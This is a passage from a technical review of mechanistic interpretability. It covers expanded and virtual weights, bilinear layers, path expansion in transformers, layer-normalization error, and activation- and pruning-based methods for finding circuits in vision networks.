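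Factoring the weights themselves wouldn't separate the cases. Voss and colleagues warn that the basic version of this method, applied to a boundary detector, puts high-to-low and low-to-high frequency detectors in the same component because both excite the boundary detector. They add that activation functions apply to neurons rather than to the components being analyzed, and that if every neuron has its own set of components, it becomes hard to combine the results into a description of the whole network.

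In many cases, a simpler precaution is to stop multiplying at the neurons where the paths separate. The expanded weights from conv2d2 to each high-low frequency detector are easy to interpret, and so are those from the detectors to neuron 345. The influence is hidden only when the two directions are added up. This works if someone has already identified the important neurons in between, but part of the appeal of expanded weights is not having to do that.

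### Bilinear layers

Instead of correcting the products, researchers can train a network in which products are exact. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, in *Weight-based interpretability*, explain that nobody can know what a ReLU will output without running an input through it, so no simple formula describes how the input features interact. Their research paper, *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), studies networks without this obstacle. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a stack of layers in which every input connects to every neuron. Transformers contain one in each block.)

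Many current language models use gated linear units in their MLPs. Such a unit computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one of them through a non-linear function, and multiplies the results together. A bilinear layer omits the non-linear function. With weights $w_a$ and $v_a$, the output of neuron $a$ is

$$g_a(x) = (w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ai}\, v_{aj}\; x_i x_j.$$

The layer is still non-linear because it multiplies inputs with each other, but its formula is the same for every input, with no gates that depend on the data. For each neuron, every pair of inputs has an interaction weight, and these weights form a matrix. If a later quantity is a weighted sum of the neurons, such as the score for a category, its matrix is the same weighted sum of the neurons' matrices. The entries for $x_i x_j$ and $x_j x_i$ multiply the same product, so replacing both with their average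 gives a symmetric matrix $Q$ without changing the result, $t = x^\top Q x$.

A bilinear neuron can't calculate $|L - R|$, but it can calculate the square:

$$(L - R)^2 = L^2 - 2LR + R^2, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Texture on either side excites the target because the diagonal entries of $Q$ are ones, and texture on both sides cancels because of the negative entries. This matrix describes the detector's behaviour completely, whereas the expanded weights of the ReLU version were zero for both inputs. The detector's gradient, $2Qx$, still changes sign with the context, but the expected gradient is exactly $2Q\bar{x}$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average input. Calculating it requires only the average activity of each source, not knowledge of which neurons tend to fire together.

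The matrix for a real layer is too large to interpret entry by entry, so Pearce and colleagues split it into eigenvectors. These are patterns $u_m$ of input activity, at right angles to each other, for which

$$t = \sum_m \lambda_m\, (u_m \cdot x)^2.$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda_m$ measures how strongly a pattern raises or lowers the output. The small boundary detector has one nonzero eigenvalue, 2, whose pattern is proportional to (1, −1). Because of the square, a pattern and its exact opposite have the same effect, while an input that matches parts of both has a smaller effect. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, this behaviour produced edge detectors, including one for the gap between trouser legs.

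Most of the paper's image tests used a network with a single bilinear layer and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For each digit, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were large enough to matter. The two most important patterns for the digit 5 detected its top stroke at different positions, and the next two detected the bottom part. The patterns that counted against a 5 were less intuitive, though one was an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 has a horizontal stroke.

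Several results suggest that these patterns describe what the network computes. Keeping only a few of them per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. Networks of the same size trained from different starting points had similar top patterns, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical. Pearce and colleagues used the patterns to make adversarial examples, which are images altered so that the network misclassifies them.

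One test with a known answer came from an interpretability challenge, in which contestants had to work out how a network labelled MNIST images. The rule was to answer "true" if an image was similar either to one particular picture of a 1 or to the negative of that picture. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose pattern was the picture itself. That pattern alone was enough to do the task. Like the boundary detector, this rule gives the same answer for a picture and its negative, so adding up paths with opposite signs could easily have hidden it. The earlier solution to the challenge needed the original dataset and a hint about what to look for, but the comparison is not quite fair, since the new method can't be applied to the network that the contestants received.

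Using bilinear layers appears to reduce accuracy only slightly. The MNIST networks, trained with different amounts of random noise added to the images, classified between 97.2% and 98.1% of the test images correctly. More noise made the patterns look more like digits, but the network trained with the most noise was the least accurate. Pearce and colleagues report that in earlier work on language modelling, bilinear layers beat ordinary ReLU layers and came close to SwiGLU, the gated unit in many competitive models. In their own tests, the loss was equal for the same training time and marginally worse for the same amount of data.

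They also studied a six-layer language model trained on children's stories. Using features from sparse autoencoders as the inputs and outputs of a bilinear layer, they found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word by combining a feature for positive or negative sentiment with one for negations such as "not". Approximations that used only a few eigenvectors correlated well with many of the output features.

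These methods don't help with an existing ReLU network, because they require training a bilinear one in its place. They are also exact mainly for one layer at a time. Two bilinear layers in a row multiply four inputs together, so their combined weights apply to groups of four inputs rather than pairs. A layer with 512 inputs has about 131,000 pairs, counting an input paired with itself, and about 2.9 billion groups of four. In principle, one could multiply the weights across any number of bilinear layers exactly, but the result soon becomes too large to store, let alone interpret. In a transformer, replacing the MLPs with bilinear ones also leaves attention and normalization in place.

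The same formula works for convolutions, with pairs of offsets as well as pairs of channels. In a 5×5 bilinear convolution applied directly to mixed3a's 256 channels, each target neuron would have 6,400 inputs and about 20 million interaction weights, compared with 6,400 expanded weights for a neuron in an ordinary convolution. A bilinear version of InceptionV1 would also need average pooling from the start of training, because max pooling would bring back gates that depend on the image.

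Even exact weights can be hard to interpret, because some may be interference weights, connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from the Transformer Circuits Thread, examines these weights.

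## Virtual weights in transformers, December 2021

Bilinear layers have to be built into a network before training, but the transformers behind current language models already have a linear path between their layers, so weights multiplied across it need no correction for ReLUs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named these products virtual weights. The AI company Anthropic published the paper ten months after *Visualizing Weights*, and Chris Olah led the project.

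### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, or list of numbers, which starts as the token's row in a table called the embedding. Every layer calculates another vector and adds it to this one. After the last layer, the model multiplies the sum by a matrix called the unembedding, which gives a score for each token that could come next.

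This running sum is the residual stream. If we leave out biases, the stream that reaches layer $m$ is

$$x^{(m)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell < m} W_O^{\ell}\, a^{\ell},$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the embedding, $a^\ell$ holds the activities inside layer $\ell$, and $W_O^\ell$ holds that layer's output weights. Researchers say that a layer "writes" to the stream when it adds its output and "reads" from it when it multiplies the stream by its own input weights, $W_I^m$. Multiplying both sides of the formula by those input weights gives

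$$W_I^m x^{(m)} = W_I^m x^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell < m} \big(W_I^m W_O^{\ell}\big)\, a^{\ell}.$$

The matrix in brackets is the virtual weight matrix between layers $\ell$ and $m$. Each entry is the amount that one unit of activity in a neuron in the earlier layer adds to the sum of a neuron in the later layer, however many layers lie between them.

As an example, take a stream with only two dimensions. For each unit of activity, a source neuron in layer 1 adds 2 to the first dimension and 1 to the second. A target neuron in layer 3 has input weights of 3 and −1. The virtual weight is

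$$3 \times 2 + (-1) \times 1 = 5.$$

The four stored weights mean little individually. If we swapped the two dimensions throughout the model, or rotated the stream and adjusted every matrix to match, the model would behave exactly as before. The stored weights would change, but the virtual weight would still be 5. Elhage and colleagues say that the stream has no privileged basis. Unlike with a neuron in InceptionV1, it makes no sense to ask what dimension 1 of the stream responds to, but the virtual weights between neurons are well defined.

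The stream is also a bottleneck. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. With 768 dimensions and 3,072 neurons per layer, there are about 9.4 million virtual weights between two MLP layers, but their matrix has a rank of at most 768. In InceptionV1, each bottleneck layer serves one branch, whereas every layer of a transformer shares the same stream. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1, and so do the neurons that have yet to read from it. This crowding is thought to be the source of interference weights.

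### Only the direct route

Expanded weights and virtual weights are both products of stored weights, but they differ in two ways. First, a virtual weight crosses no activation function, because the source's activation function comes before $a^\ell$ and the target's comes after the sum. Expanded weights usually cross the ReLUs of the layers between and have to replace them. Elhage and colleagues remark that the transformer's linear residual stream is very unusual. Even ResNets, the most similar architecture in wide use, apply non-linear functions to the stream itself or whenever a layer reads from it. For example, CLIP's image half applies a ReLU at the end of each block.

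The second difference is that a virtual weight covers only the direct route. Suppose layer 2 of the small example contains a ReLU neuron with input weights of 1 and −1, and the neuron adds 4 to the second dimension per unit of activity. The source raises this neuron's sum by 2 − 1 = 1. When the neuron is on, this adds 4 to the second dimension, which changes the target's sum by −4. The expanded weight includes both routes, so it is 5 − 4 = 1.

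| | Middle neuron off | Middle neuron on |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight | 5 | 5 |
| Expanded weight | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 5 | 1 |

The virtual weight describes the direct path from the source exactly, but the source may also have influence through the layers in between. In a deep model, these indirect paths can vastly outnumber the direct one.

In the extreme case, a later layer removes what an earlier one wrote. If the middle neuron had input weights of 0.4 and 0.2 and output weights of −2 and −1, it would have an activity of 1 for each unit of the source and would subtract exactly what the source added. The source's contribution would never reach the target, yet the virtual weight would still be 5. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in real models, including MLP neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions. *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution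 memory*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, examines a case where later components remove an earlier component's output. Such removal matters for direct logit attribution, a common method that multiplies a component's output by the unembedding to estimate its effect on the scores.

### How exact is "up to layer normalization"?

In most transformers, a layer normalization comes before every read. It subtracts the average of the stream's values from each of them, divides by their standard deviation, and then multiplies and shifts each one by trained constants:

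$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} \odot \gamma + \beta.$$

Everything in layer normalization except the division by the standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ is a fixed linear operation plus a constant, so it can be merged into the input weights. The contribution of a source is therefore its virtual weight times its activity, divided by $\sigma(x)$, which depends on the text and changes from token to token.

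Normalization divides everything a layer reads at one token by the same number, so it doesn't affect which source contributes most there. Elhage and colleagues point out that paths through different layers are harder to compare, since each layer has its own divisor. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by studying small transformers without normalization, where virtual weights are exactly linear.

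The dependence on $\sigma$ causes a bigger problem when a source is removed, because removing it changes the divisor. Suppose the normalization divides the stream by its length, and the stream is (3, 4), with a length of 5. The target reads only the second dimension, so it gets 4/5 = 0.8. Removing a source that contributed (3, 0) changes the stream to (0, 4), so the target gets 4/4 = 1, even though the virtual weight from that source to the target is zero.

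Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much this matters in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. For every attention head, they compared direct logit attribution, which keeps the divisor fixed, with the change in the correct token's score when they subtracted the head's output just before the final normalization. Over 1,000 passages of 512 tokens, the average error was 49% of the average effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. So a result that holds "up to layer normalization" can be off by about half the size of the effect, even on the direct route.

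They also reduced the error to zero by replacing each divisor with a constant, one normalization at a time, and training the model a little further after each replacement. The models without normalization predicted text almost as well as the originals, apart from a few sequences on which the largest one failed badly. However, they are slightly different models, so their virtual weights are not exact for the originals.

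### Path expansion

Elhage and colleagues wanted to trace how the input tokens influence the output scores. They studied small transformers with attention layers but no MLPs, and they left layer normalization out of their equations.

An attention layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel and move information between tokens. For each token, a head calculates an attention pattern, which is a set of weights over that token and the ones before it that add up to 1. It multiplies each of those tokens' stream vectors by a value matrix $W_V$, averages the results according to the pattern, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the stream. If $A_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$, the output at token $i$ is

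$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j.$$

Once we fix the pattern, this is only multiplication by constants and addition, so we can multiply weights straight through a head. For a model with one layer of heads, doing so gives the scores at token $i$ as

$$T_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\; t_j,$$

where $t_j$ identifies the token at position $j$, $W_E$ is the embedding, $W_U$ is the unembedding and $W_{OV}^h$ stands for head $h$'s product $W_O W_V$. The paper calls this path expansion, because it turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per path.

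The first term depends only on the current token, so it can only capture which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In the second term, an entry of $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ shows how much attending to one token raises or lowers the score of another. These products connect tokens, which researchers can read directly, while products in InceptionV1 usually connect neurons that researchers first have to interpret.

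With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each head's matrix has 2.5 billion entries, although its rank is no higher than the head's internal size, 64 or 128 in these models. The researchers searched for the largest entries and found that most heads in one-layer models mainly copy. When such a head attends to a token, it raises the score of the same token or a similar one. A summary based on eigenvalues supported this finding, classing 10 of the 12 heads in one model as copying heads.

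The products also explained some odd predictions. A head's attention pattern depends on the current token and the earlier one, while its matrix depends on the earlier token and the output token, so no part of the head depends on all three. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The researchers called these errors bugs and often found them, but didn't measure how much they hurt the model's performance.

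### What fixed attention patterns hide

The model calculates the attention patterns from the stream too. Each head multiplies the stream at token $i$ by a query matrix $W_Q$ and the stream at token $j$ by a key matrix $W_K$. The product of the two resulting vectors is the attention score,

$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j,$$

and a function called softmax turns a token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A head therefore has three sets of input weights, and as Tan and colleagues spell out, every earlier component has three virtual weight matrices into it, for queries, keys and values. Fixing the patterns keeps the influence through values and discards the other two.

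Treating attention patterns as fixed would have hidden the most interesting mechanism in the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined most closely. Some heads in its second layer are induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Suppose token B follows token A early in a text, and A then appears again. A head in the first layer has copied information about each token to the position after it, so the position of B contains information about A. The induction head's query at the second A matches that information in the key at B, so the head attends to B and raises B's score as the next token. With fixed patterns, the equation shows a second-layer head that copies B, but the first-layer head that made this possible seems to do nothing.

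An earlier head can also have a small gradient even though the prediction depends on it. When nearly all of a later head's attention is on one token, softmax is almost flat, so a small change to the key barely affects the attention pattern.

Multiplied weights can still reveal such connections if they include the key matrix. To measure how strongly a first-layer head $h_1$ feeds the keys of a second-layer head $h_2$, the researchers calculated

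$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert\; \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert},$$

where $W_{QK}$ is $W_Q^\top W_K$ and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. They subtracted the value expected for random matrices of the same shape, a control that was missing from the work on InceptionV1 and CLIP. The result seemed to show only one important connection of any kind, from a head that attends to the previous token into the keys of the induction heads.

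The researchers later found that a bug in the library that multiplied the matrices had changed the order of the factors, which affects this measure but not a product's eigenvalues. The corrected version still showed the main connection but also showed more composition, and two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The description of induction heads didn't depend only on this measure. When the researchers gave the model a random sequence of tokens three times in a row, the heads attended to the tokens that the description predicted.

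Explaining attention patterns remained a separate task for years. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) describes a method for adding such explanations to circuits that trace a language model's computation.

### Removing the composed heads

When one head's value matrix is applied to the output of an earlier head, the two act like a single head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$, and its weights are the product $W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$. For example, two heads that each attend one token back combine into a virtual head that attends two tokens back.

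The researchers had seen no significant composition of this kind in the two-layer model, but many small terms could still matter together. They couldn't simply set these terms to zero, because the model never calculates them separately. Their solution was to run the model several times with the same attention patterns. Let $H_1$ and $H_2$ stand for everything that the heads in each layer do once the patterns are fixed. The final stream is then

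$$(I + H_2)(I + H_1)\,x = x + H_1 x + H_2 x + H_2 H_1 x.$$

This expansion looks like the one for two blocks of CLIP, but it doesn't ignore any ReLUs. The last term contains all the virtual attention heads, and the following procedure isolates it.

| Run | Added to the stream | Final stream | Saved for the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the heads' normal outputs | all four terms | attention patterns |
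| 2 | nothing | $x$ | $H_1x$ and $H_2x$ |
| 3 | outputs saved in run 2 | $x + H_1x + H_2x$ | $H_1x$ and $H_2x + H_2H_1x$ |
| 4 | outputs saved in run 3 | all four terms | |

The loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, should fall from run to run as more terms are restored. The improvement from run 2 to run 3 is the effect of single heads, and the improvement from run 3 to run 4 is the effect of pairs of heads. A deeper model would need more runs, one for each extra head that a path can pass through.

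The pairs of heads had "a pretty small marginal effect". The researchers concluded that studies of such a model should focus on the direct path and single heads, especially those in the second layer. A path product can be exact but may still describe something that barely affects the model's predictions.

The test doesn't measure influence on attention patterns, since all the runs shared the same ones. It also measures the pairs as a group, averaged over text, so a few pairs could matter in rare contexts or cancel each other out. And it covers only one small model. With 12 heads per layer, a two-layer model has 24 heads and 144 pairs, while a 12-layer model has 144 heads and 9,504 pairs. The researchers thought virtual heads might be much more important in larger models.

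### What carried over from InceptionV1

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the approach they had used on InceptionV1 needed significant rethinking for language models. Attention heads have no counterpart in a convolutional network, and attention scores multiply two inputs together. They still saw their matrix products as an answer to the problem posed in *Visualizing Weights* of how to put weights into a context where people can understand them. In places they also called these products "expanded weights".

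The researchers thought that arranging weights by position had a counterpart in transformers too. In InceptionV1, the 25 weights between two curve detectors are much easier to understand as a 5×5 grid than as 25 separate numbers. In a transformer, path expansion also gives each pair of neurons a set of weights, one for the direct path and one for each attention head. If every head always attended to a fixed relative position, the result would be an ordinary convolution. Real heads may attend to something like the previous verb, so they described the structure as a convolution whose positions can depend on meaning.

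"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" expects MLP layers to need the older method almost unchanged. Weights can't be multiplied through these layers exactly because they contain GELU, a nonlinear activation function similar to ReLU but smooth. The alternative is to work out what each neuron responds to and then study the weights on either side of it. In a one-layer model, one product shows which tokens excite a neuron directly, another shows which tokens excite it through each head, and $W_U W_O$ shows how the neuron changes the output scores.

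This plan depends on neurons that people can interpret, and the researchers had found few in language models. Those they could interpret were about 5% of the way through a model and responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so virtual weights between neurons left most of a language model unexplained. In later work, researchers calculated virtual weights between learned features instead.

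## Vision circuits found from activations and pruning, 2022 to 2025

InceptionV1 has nothing like a transformer's residual stream, so weights multiplied across several of its layers have to cross ReLUs. After 2021, several groups looked for circuits in convolutional networks without multiplying weights. They ran images through the network and kept the connections that mattered on those images, as Summit had done more simply in 2019. On a real image the ReLUs are in their real states, so paths through inactive ReLUs don't count. The results can also be used to check older work. If a search based on activity finds the same neurons that someone found by reading weights, the weights were probably a fair guide.

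### Pruning away everything but one neuron

Olah and colleagues had explained a car detector in mixed4c by its connections to three neurons in mixed4b, which respond to windows, wheels and car bodies. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) asked what justified ignoring the detector's other connections, and how well such a reduced circuit would reproduce the detector's activity. They automated the choice of which connections to keep by pruning, which means deleting weights from a trained network, and didn't retrain the weights that were left.

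They pruned whole kernels, each of which is the grid of weights between one pair of neurons. Let $c(p)$ be the amount that a kernel adds to its output neuron's sum at position $p$, and let $f$ be the activity of the target, the neuron to preserve. The score they ended up using, ActGrad, is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \left|\, c(p)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial c(p)} \right|,$$

where $N$ is the number of positions. Each term estimates how much $f$ would change if the kernel's contribution at that position were zero. The derivative is a sum over open paths from the kernel's output neuron to the target, so the score resembles an expanded weight that also takes account of the gates and of how active the source is.

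Hamblin and colleagues tested ActGrad and two similar gradient-based scores on AlexNet, VGG11, ResNet18 and InceptionV1, and on a second AlexNet that they trained to have many near-zero kernels. In each network they chose 60 neurons, scored the kernels on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and kept between 99% and 0.1% of the kernels that lead to each neuron. They correlated the neuron's activity before pruning with its activity after. The three scores did about equally well, and better than ranking kernels by the average size of their weights.

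This comparison is with single weights, and multiplied weights might have done better. Suppose one kernel has a weight of 5 but reaches the target only through a later weight of 0.01, while another has a weight of 1 and reaches it through a weight of 2. Ranking by size puts the first kernel ahead, but the products along the two paths are 0.05 and 2, which puts the second ahead. Hamblin and colleagues gave cases like this as their reason for using gradients, but products of weights handle them too. The team didn't try products as a score or compare their circuits with one read from weights.

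Some circuits needed very few kernels. For neuron 56 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer, 13 of 12,864 kernels were enough to produce activity highly correlated with the original. The neuron seemed to respond mostly to a magenta dot at the middle right of its patch, although its feature visualization suggested something more complicated. In the AlexNet with many near-zero kernels, half of the kernels were enough for a correlation above 0.99 in all 896 neurons tested.

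The correlation is a forgiving measure, though. A circuit whose responses are all half as large as they should be gets a perfect score, and because the researchers used the absolute value, so does one whose responses are upside down. Scoring kernels separately also doesn't guarantee that the survivors join up. When only 0.1% of the kernels remained, 81% of the circuits had no connected path from the image to the target. (These circuits counted as having a correlation of zero.)

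The method revealed more when the researchers pruned for the same neuron on different sets of images. Neuron 9 in the last convolutional layer responds both to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. Pruning on the terrier photographs gave a circuit that preserved the response to terriers much better than the response to metal, and pruning on the metal photographs did the reverse. The two circuits shared most of their first-layer kernels but diverged in later layers. When the researchers instead split the photographs at random, with both subjects in each half, the resulting circuits overlapped heavily. An expanded weight into this neuron would add the terrier and metal circuits together.

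In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) extended the method to AlexNet's 1,000 output categories. They scored each weight by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the category's output, averaged over images. They then deleted the lowest-scored weights, starting with the fully connected layers near the output, until accuracy fell below a chosen threshold. To measure accuracy, they ran the full network but replaced one category's output with that of its pruned circuit. They counted how often the network correctly chose that category and subtracted how often it chose the category wrongly.

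On 30 new images per category, the circuits averaged 47.5%, compared with 52.3% for the full network. Their average sparsity was 45.3%. Andrade and Konkle don't specify whether this is the share of weights kept or removed, but either way the network could recognize a typical category with roughly half of its weights. Most pairs of categories had very similar circuits. Andrade and Konkle did not compare these circuits with expanded weights or with a circuit read from weights.

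### The car circuit found again

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, did compare the two approaches, using the car detector that had prompted the earlier questions. Their score, Cross-Layer Attribution, connects neurons in successive layers of a circuit. For source $m$ and target $n$ it is

$$\text{attr}(m,n) = \text{average over images of}\;\; |a_m|\; \frac{\partial \lVert h_n \rVert}{\partial a_m},$$

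where $a_m$ is the source's activity and $\lVert h_n \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the target's squared activities. To build a circuit, they kept a fixed number of neurons in each layer, choosing those with the highest total scores to the circuit's neurons in the layers on either side. They repeated this back and forth until the choice stopped changing.

They ran the search on 100 photographs of taxis, minivans, pickups and sports cars, keeping five neurons per layer. It found the car detector, neuron 447 of mixed4c, all three of the mixed4b neurons that Olah and colleagues had picked by the size of their weights, and other neurons that respond to cars. Five neurons drawn at random from the 512 in mixed4b would include those three about once in two million draws. The match is weaker evidence than those odds suggest, because both searches were for neurons that respond to cars, and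 there are far fewer than 512 of those.

Judging by its position in the channel list, neuron 447 is on the 5×5 branch of mixed4c, behind a bottleneck, so Olah and colleagues were reading expanded weights. The match is some evidence that expanded weights identify the right sources over this short distance.

The comparison doesn't confirm the other findings from the weights. The weights showed that the detector looks for windows at the top of its patch and wheels at the bottom, but Cross-Layer Attribution gives each pair of neurons a single number with no positions. An inhibitory source tends to have a negative gradient, so the search would seldom select it. The comparison also doesn't include the sizes of the weights.

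Rajaram and colleagues then tested whether their circuits affect the network's classifications. They retrained InceptionV1 to sort composite pictures of two objects into 20 categories, each a particular pair from a set of ten objects, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas. For one object at a time, they set the circuit's neurons in one layer to zero, let this change only the circuit's neurons in the next layer, and restored everything else. After they cut the sports car circuit this way, the network responded to a picture of a sports car and a loafer by giving roughly equal probability to every category containing a loafer, which suggests that it still detected the loafer but not the car.

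They also cut circuits of the same size chosen in other ways. Cutting the most active neurons had a clear effect, though a much smaller one than cutting the neurons found by their own search. Cutting random neurons or those with the largest weights had a negligible effect. In another test, on the original InceptionV1, they replaced the activity along a circuit's paths with activity from a picture of bananas. Doing this to their car circuit again changed the network's output more than doing it to a circuit chosen by the size of weights.

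These results probably understate how well reading weights works. In the composite-picture test, Rajaram and colleagues describe the weight-based method only as choosing the neurons in each layer with the largest weights. If that means the largest weights overall, the method would choose the same neurons for tabby cats and sports cars, so there is no reason to expect it to remove either one in particular. Olah and colleagues had started from a neuron they already knew detected cars and looked at the largest weights into it. A fairer test would do the same for each object.

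The most practical result came from CLIP, which can mistake a red traffic light for a green one if someone writes "green traffic light" on the picture. Using 50 images, the researchers found a circuit that responds to the text. Removing it cut 6% of the connections in one layer and raised accuracy on the altered pictures from 3% to 87%. They had tried three layers and several circuit sizes, and the 87% comes from a favourable choice among them.

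### Silencing one neuron at a time

The gradient estimates the effect of removing a neuron, but researchers can also just remove it. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, set a source neuron to zero on one image and recorded the change in each neuron of the next layer. If $t$ is a target's activity and $t_0$ its activity without the source, the basis of their neuron sensitivity score is

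$$\max(0,\; t - t_0).$$

They then scaled the scores by their total. They started from neurons that were unusually active on the image and followed high scores from layer to layer. They also required the source and the target to share many of their most activating images, because a source can strongly affect a target that responds to something unrelated.

Of the scores used in these studies, the sensitivity score is the closest to what expanded weights are meant to estimate, but the two should differ in some cases. For the texture on the left in the small boundary detector, the unscaled sensitivity scores on the four example images would be 3, 1, 0 and 0, while the expanded weight is always 0. For neuron 208 of mixed3b, which detects an absence of colour, the expanded weights from colour neurons are strongly negative, while the sensitivity score would be 0 because removing an inhibitory source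 can only raise the target.

To test the circuits, Kwon and colleagues removed all the neurons in them and measured the network's average output score on 100 random ImageNet images. For comparison, they removed the same number of neurons at random, or from outside the circuits.

| Network | Nothing removed | Circuits removed | Random neurons removed | Neurons outside the circuits removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
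| ResNet50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

The circuits clearly contain neurons that matter. The test is less informative about the connections, because every circuit starts from very active neurons, and removing active neurons does more damage than removing quiet ones. It would have been better to compare the circuits with the most active neurons, as Rajaram and colleagues did.

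In a separate test, Kwon and colleagues removed individual connections in the last block of ResNet50. Removing those with the highest scores lowered performance, but removing connections chosen by Cross-Layer Attribution lowered it slightly more. In a survey of 33 people, more than 90% found the connections between neurons appropriate, although the requirement for shared images would make most connections look sensible even if the network didn't rely on them. Kwon and colleagues didn't compare any of this with weights.

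### The missing measurement

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a measurement of how well expanded weights predict the effects of ablation in a convolutional network. The closest is the match on the car circuit, which involves four neurons and a single bottleneck. No comparison seems to exist for products across several layers, where ReLUs and pooling should cause larger errors.

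*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes two ways to connect features in neighbouring layers: multiply them by the weights in between, or remove one and find the feature that best matches the resulting change in the next layer. A researcher could easily compare these methods by applying both to a few thousand pairs of neurons and plotting one result against the other. For a fair comparison, they would have to multiply each expanded weight by the source neuron's activity on the image. Repeating the comparison with the real gradient in place of the expanded weight would show how much of the remaining error comes from the gates.

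### Dependence on the images

Circuits found from activity also depend on which images someone chooses, a weakness that expanded weights avoid. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) report in *Certified Circuits* that replacing a few images with others of the same kind can change a circuit substantially. They propose repeating the search 1,000 times, each time leaving out a random subset averaging 60% of the images, and keeping only the neurons that appear in more than 95% of the searches. These settings guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, that changing any one image won't alter the decision to keep a neuron.

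In ResNet-101, neurons that failed this test often responded to things that accompany the object, such as hands and wrists for digital watches. The best stable circuits kept 34% of the neurons on average and recognized 95% of the images in their category, while ordinary circuits kept 70% and recognized 83%. The full network recognized 78%. The drop in size is more convincing than the rise in accuracy, because the test contains no images of other categories. A circuit can therefore beat the full network, and a watch circuit that labeled every image "watch" would score 100%.

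Andrade and Konkle found that four images per category were enough to rank AlexNet's weights stably, so the problem may be milder for some methods. In vision transformers, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits varied between runs but became more consistent when more images were used. Even a stable circuit would describe only how the network processes the kind of image used to find it.

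### Effects without routes

Gradients and ablation measure only the total effect of one neuron on another, without separating the paths that carry it. In InceptionV1, a source in one mixed layer may reach a target in the next through many bottleneck channels. In a residual network, the total also includes the identity route. One of the ResNet50 circuits that Kwon and colleagues display contains channel 861 in four successive blocks, which the identity route alone could produce by carrying the channel's value forward. The weights can be used to separate this copying from what the convolutions add, but the sensitivity score can't.

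Correlated activity is even weaker evidence that one neuron influences another, because two neurons can respond to the same images simply because both receive input from a third. *Transformer Connectomics* (2026), which compares connections between attention heads based on correlations with those based on weights, acknowledges this problem. It also acknowledges that a product of weights shows that one head could influence another, but not that it does so on a given input. The four vision studies are less affected by the problem with correlations because they all use gradients or ablation, and Kwon and colleagues use shared images only as an extra condition.

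Another problem with pruning is that the remaining network can work differently from the original. Consider a neuron that computes ReLU($u - v$) and never fires because $v$ is larger than $u$ on every image. If pruning removes the connection from $v$, the neuron fires whenever $u$ is positive, and the circuit may come to depend on a neuron that was never active in the full network. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* documents language-model neurons that changed roles in this way, and cites earlier work in which pruning alone made vision networks with random weights perform well. Those methods searched for the combination of deletions that gave the best performance. Hamblin's and Andrade's methods only rank connections and remove the lowest-ranked ones, so they are less likely to create a circuit that the original network didn't use, but neither study checked whether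 the remaining neurons kept their original roles.

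## Virtual weights checked against data, 2025 and 2026

No one has systematically compared multiplied weights with measured effects in convolutional networks, but researchers began doing this for transformers in 2025. A virtual weight through the residual stream crosses no ReLU on its direct route, so if it doesn't match the measured effect, the cause must be something other than ReLU gating.

### Exact weights that never matter

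The cause seems to be superposition, in which a language model represents far more features than its residual stream has dimensions. The features' directions therefore can't all be at right angles to each other.

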